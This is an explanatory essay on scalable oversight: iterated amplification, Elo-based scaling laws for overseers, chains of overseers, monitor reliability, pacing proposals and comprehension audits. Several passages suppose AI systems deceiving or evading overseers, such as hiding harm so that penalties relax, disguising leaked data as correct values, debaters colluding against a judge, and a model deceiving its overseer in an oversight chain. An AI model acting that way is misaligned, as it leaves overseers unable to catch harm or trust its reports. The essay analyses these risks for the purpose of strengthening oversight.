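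Human supervisors might also be easier to copy than small models. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text. Such a model could reproduce human mistakes more readily than the students in their experiments reproduced the mistakes of a GPT-2-level model. Its performance could then decline more steeply after the early improvement than theirs did.

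## Oversight schemes that assume a fixed capability gap

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor was weaker than its student from the start. In a long training run, an overseer could start stronger than the learner and fall behind as the learner improves. As with reward-model drift, the correct grades don't change, but earlier evidence that the overseer can tell good work from bad goes out of date.

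This is part of a wider problem called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Only the second involves a capability gap, since an overseer who is short of time may still be able to check the work. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses a scalable oversight protocol in production.

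### An overseer that improves with the learner

In Paul Christiano's scheme, the overseer has to stay more capable than the learner. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, one sketch of the idea, notes that rating an AI system's actions works best when the overseer is very smart. A weak agent can oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking for longer. The human overseer can also consult a copy of the AI system while rating its actions, so the overseer improves as the system does.

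*Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) gives the example of a question-answering system that doesn't know whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. It does know how to measure solubility, and that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. A person who asks it these simpler questions can work out that sugar is about six times more soluble. The person and the system together give a better answer than the system alone, and the system can then train on that answer.

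Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method called iterated amplification:

1. A person breaks a question into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current learner answer the subquestions, and the person combines their answers.
3. The learner trains to give the combined answer directly.
4. The improved learner answers the subquestions in the next round.

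At first the learner answers at random, so the person does all the useful work. Later, the person mostly coordinates copies of the learner. Throughout training, the person and the copies together should be "modestly smarter" than the learner alone. The scheme therefore rebuilds the overseer as training goes on instead of using one of fixed ability, and it relies on the overseer staying slightly more capable than the learner.

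The gap persists only if a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues think this is likely because human organisations often outperform individuals, and because even a small improvement is enough. If ten copies do 10% better than one, the learner still has something to learn. But if coordination adds nothing, the target is just the learner's own answer, and training only reinforces it.

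Christiano uses the word "obstruction" for a level of ability that amplification can't get past. A possible example is a group of people trying to write a textbook on general relativity when each of them works for only one day and has never seen calculus. Nobody could learn the theory in a day, so the group would have to write correct sentences about a theory that none of its members understands.

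Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, with a simple program in place of the person. In one task, the learner sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and must say where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. The program splits a question about 2k shuffles into two questions about k shuffles. If the learner answers each of these correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the combined answer is right about 90% of the time. The training targets for harder questions are therefore poor until the learner has nearly mastered the easier ones.

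On all five tasks, the learner did almost as well as one trained on the true answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed about twice as much computation per question but far less outside help. The program supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, whereas training on true answers took tens of millions of examples.

To save the expert's time, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate how the expert splits questions into subquestions and combines the answers. The learner's answers changed as it improved, so they kept retraining this second model. They also took the answers to subquestions from a running average of the learner over about 1,000 batches. This made training more stable, much as using an older copy of the network does in Q-learning.

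These experiments show that a learner can follow a target that it helps to produce. But every task came with a known method for breaking it into parts, so the experiments don't show that people can break up real problems in the same way.

### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's success changes with the gap. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to escape or mislead it. They had language models play each other in both roles and gave every model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

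p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

If the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard wins 50% of games. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins about 9%, and every further 400 points divides the Guard's odds by ten.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They propose that skill at a game, E, depends on general ability, g, in three stages:

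- E = E₁ when g is below g₁, because the model can't really play.
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂.
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂, because the model already plays as well as it can.

The slope α is (E₂ − E₁)/(g₂ − g₁), where the learner's skill rises from E₁ to E₂ as its general rating rises from g₁ to g₂. Suppose skill rises by 400 points as the general rating goes from 1,100 to 1,300, and is flat outside that range, so α is 2. A learner whose general rating goes from 900 to 1,100 becomes no harder to oversee. Over the next 200 points, the success rate of an overseer that was evenly matched with the learner falls from 50% to 9%. Above 1,300, further gains in general rating don't change the success rate. Developers could not detect the coming drop by testing a learner rated below 1,100.

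Engels and colleagues first checked this pattern on a counting game. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning strategy is to leave the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16, because the player can then answer any move with one that makes the two add up to 5. For example, if the total is 16 and the opponent adds 2, the player adds 3 and wins.

The models read the rules and wrote programs, which then played each other. Skill was flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models found the winning strategy. Some weaker models didn't fit the curve. Engels and colleagues suspect this is partly because Chatbot Arena ratings reflect what people like as well as how capable a model is.

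Their debate game is closer to real oversight. Two debaters (the Houdinis) defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and each can read everything said so far. A judge (the Guard) then reads the transcript and picks a winner. When the question is about an article, the judge can't see the article, so the debaters know more.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges with more general ability were more accurate, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. Two other question sets gave similar results. On the fourth, BoolQ, ability made little difference for either judges or debaters. Engels and colleagues expected debaters' ability to have little effect because, in an adversarial format, a stronger model also argues better for the true answer.

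### Chains of overseers

A developer could oversee a very capable model through a chain of smaller steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every check has to succeed, so the chance of success over n steps is the product

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Smaller steps make each check easier, but taking more of them adds chances to fail. The table applies the two formulas to a total gap of 400 points in general ability, assuming each point adds one point of skill in either role. The head start is how much higher a Guard is rated than a Houdini of the same general ability.

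| Number of steps | No head start | Head start of 300 | Head start of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% | 76% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% | 83% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% | 80% |

Engels and colleagues prove that, without a head start, a single step is better than dividing the gap, because even a tiny step succeeds only about half the time. When the head start is very large, they find that the best number of steps approaches the total gap times ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points. A chain of small steps therefore works only if the overseer has some advantage over an equally capable model. Iterated amplification tries to supply that advantage by giving the overseer many copies of the learner and more time.

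Engels and colleagues then estimated the success rate of the best chain for each of their oversight games at a general gap of 400 points. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt by an AI system. All four fall further for stronger models.

The debate figure looks much better than it is, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Engels and colleagues calculated these figures from lines fitted to single games and never ran a chain. The product formula treats the steps as independent, but a model that deceives its overseer at one step would itself be the overseer at the next, so the real success rate could be lower than the formula gives.

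### The fixed-gap argument

The Elo formula lends support to a general argument against relying on a single test of an oversight scheme:

1. Developers test the scheme at one capability gap.
2. Training then raises the learner's ability but not the overseer's.
3. The overseer becomes less reliable as the gap widens.
4. The test result therefore doesn't apply to the later learner.

Suppose the learner gains 100 points of game skill in each phase of training while the overseer stays the same. The table gives the overseer's chance of success at the start and after each of four phases.

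| | Start | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer starts level | 50% | 36% | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| Overseer starts 400 points ahead | 91% | 85% | 76% | 64% | 50% |

In the second case, a test at the start would look reassuring. The decline is slow at first, so a developer who repeated the test after one phase might attribute the change to chance.

Developers can test more than one capability gap by pairing today's learner with weaker overseers, as Engels and colleagues did, and estimating how quickly success falls as the gap widens. This forecast fails if the learner is about to cross a threshold like the one in the three-stage curve.

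Another option is to keep adjusting the scheme while it is in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a scheme in which several weak overseers score each action that a stronger agent proposes. The scheme penalizes actions that the overseers score very differently from a safe default. After each action, the penalty changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 for a safe one, α is the tolerated rate of harm, and η sets the speed of adjustment. If α is 5%, one harmful outcome raises the penalty as much as 19 safe ones lower it.

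Overman and Bayati prove that this rule keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below the target even if the agent's behaviour changes, provided that a large enough penalty prevents harm. In tests on software tasks, weak overseers held a deliberately misaligned stronger agent close to the target rate. But the rule requires an accurate record of whether each outcome was harmful. If the agent has become capable enough to hide harm, the rule will count the outcome as safe and relax the penalty.

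The second premise is false for any scheme that renews its overseer, as iterated amplification and nested oversight do. Renewal works less well if the learner turns general ability into game skill faster than the overseer does. Suppose the learner gains one point of game skill for each point of general ability, and the overseer gains half a point. If both improve by 200 points in general ability, the general gap between them stays the same, but the learner gains 100 points on the overseer in the game. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in the backdoor game, where models' skill at producing working backdoors rose much faster than their skill at finding them.

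Human overseers are harder to renew, and some evidence suggests they can get worse. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well, without saving much time on average. If that holds for the people who supervise AI research, the capability gap widens both because AI improves and because its overseers understand less.

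A common reply to the third premise is that checking work is easier than doing it. If so, the overseer has a head start, as in the second row of the table. A constant head start delays the decline but doesn't prevent it, and whether the delay is long enough to matter depends on how fast the learner improves. Christiano doubts that the advantage is large. In *Capability amplification*, he argues that once people can evaluate arguments well, a group can construct them much more easily. If evaluating arguments were much easier than solving problems, solving problems in groups should be easy too.

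The debate results are a more direct challenge, because the judges did no worse against stronger debaters. In that game, reliability depended on the judge's ability, not on the gap. This is encouraging, but the debaters always argued against each other as instructed, and Engels and colleagues point out that more advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. Accuracy may also have held steady partly because weak judges were already close to guessing and could not do much worse.

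Evidence from safety monitors suggests that some oversight failures have little to do with ability. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) had nine language models read an exchange between a user and an assistant and decide whether the assistant had revealed another customer's data. In the hardest version, the leaked value looked exactly like a correct one, so no monitor could do better than 50%. In the easiest version, the value was plainly the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every such leak without false alarms, but the models averaged 60.9%.

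Xu detected no link between the models' general capability and how far they fell short, though with nine models only a very strong link would have shown up. Telling the monitors to check whether the value was the right kind for its field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. They reached 90.0% when they could compare the exchange with a second run of the same request, in which other customers' data had been changed, and had a rule for comparing the two. When asked to imagine the second run instead, they scored 50.4%.

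So a developer may be able to fix an unreliable overseer with better instructions or more evidence instead of a stronger model. This doesn't refute the third premise, because Xu varied the ability of the monitors but not of the system they were watching. A more capable system could try to hide a leak by choosing values that look correct. The task would then be closer to the version in which no monitor, however capable, can succeed from a single exchange.

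The third premise is therefore true of some tasks and false of others. The fixed-gap argument shifts the burden of proof to developers who rely on an early test, though it doesn't show that oversight will fail. These developers need evidence about how success on that particular task changes as the learner improves.

### Limiting the change between checks

A developer can also limit how much the learner's capabilities grow between checks. Recent pacing proposals would do this for successive generations of models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-author of the iterated amplification paper, made the general case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which called for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

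In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed, as one of five principles for legislation, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this wait as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models' capabilities.

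Engels and colleagues offer a formula that helps to show what a wait can achieve. Suppose that each generation of models carries a probability p of permanent loss of control, and that generations arrive at intervals of τ. The time until there is only a 50% chance of still having control is

τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

With p at 10%, this is 6.6 generations. Lengthening the interval between generations from 60 to 90 days stretches the time from about 13 months to about 19, but the number of generations stays the same. If developers use the extra time to halve p, the number rises to 13.5. The benefit of waiting therefore depends mostly on how developers use the time. The formula also assumes that p stays constant, whereas the fixed-gap argument suggests that p would rise if oversight didn't improve with the models.

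A wait sets a minimum time between steps but doesn't limit their size. If AI systems speed up research, the model that follows a 90-day wait could be much further ahead of its overseers than earlier models were. Bodkin and colleagues describe proposals less exposed to this problem, including checkpoints set by capability and caps on the computing power that companies may use for capabilities research. Capability checkpoints fit the argument best because they tie each check to the learner's ability rather than to the calendar, but they depend on good measurements. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one researcher worried that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger it represents.

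Critics of Amodei's plan mostly object that it is too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström supposes that it would take six more generations of models to get from the start of full self-improvement to the level of capability at issue. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months.

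Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the plan a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so Lifland argues that slowing down enough probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

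The disagreement is largely about how long it takes to build an overseer that can be trusted with the next model. If it takes a few months, a wait of 60 to 90 days could be nearly enough. If it takes many years, the overseer will fall further behind with each generation despite the wait.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection to the September essay, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A company in that position has an interest in where the limits are set, which is a reason to have someone else decide when an overseer is good enough. Amodei's November proposal does include outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies.

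### Auditing the people who oversee

Pacing rules limit the learner's side of the gap. Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring the overseers' side by testing whether the people responsible for AI research still understand it. They argue that the volume of AI-written work is likely to overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece is beyond an expert's understanding. According to figures they cite from Anthropic, its Claude models led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. A model "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result, which the person can do without understanding it.

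In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it, as in a thesis defence. The team may use AI tools to find and display material but not to work out answers. At least one person on the team must show a thorough understanding of each important aspect of the design, the code and the research process. The standard for findings and analysis is lower, and nobody has to explain a model's internal workings beyond what the industry as a whole understands.

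The auditors look for understanding that existed when the team approved the work, so they give little notice and follow up on answers that sound rehearsed. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases.

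Auditors can examine only a sample. If a share f of all pieces of work would fail, n random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 25% of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, the same 17 audits give only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90. A small number of random audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but auditors need other clues to catch an early or local one. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise the failures they see.

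That last assumption again depends on the capability gap, because auditors may use AI to prepare but have to judge the answers from their own understanding. If the work becomes too advanced for the team to understand, it may be too advanced for the auditors as well. A team could also explain its design correctly and still miss a backdoor that a capable model had hidden in the code, so an audit can't replace direct tests of whether overseers catch bad work. The audit's advantage over a one-time test is that, if auditors apply the standard honestly, development stops when people fall behind and doesn't resume until they catch up.
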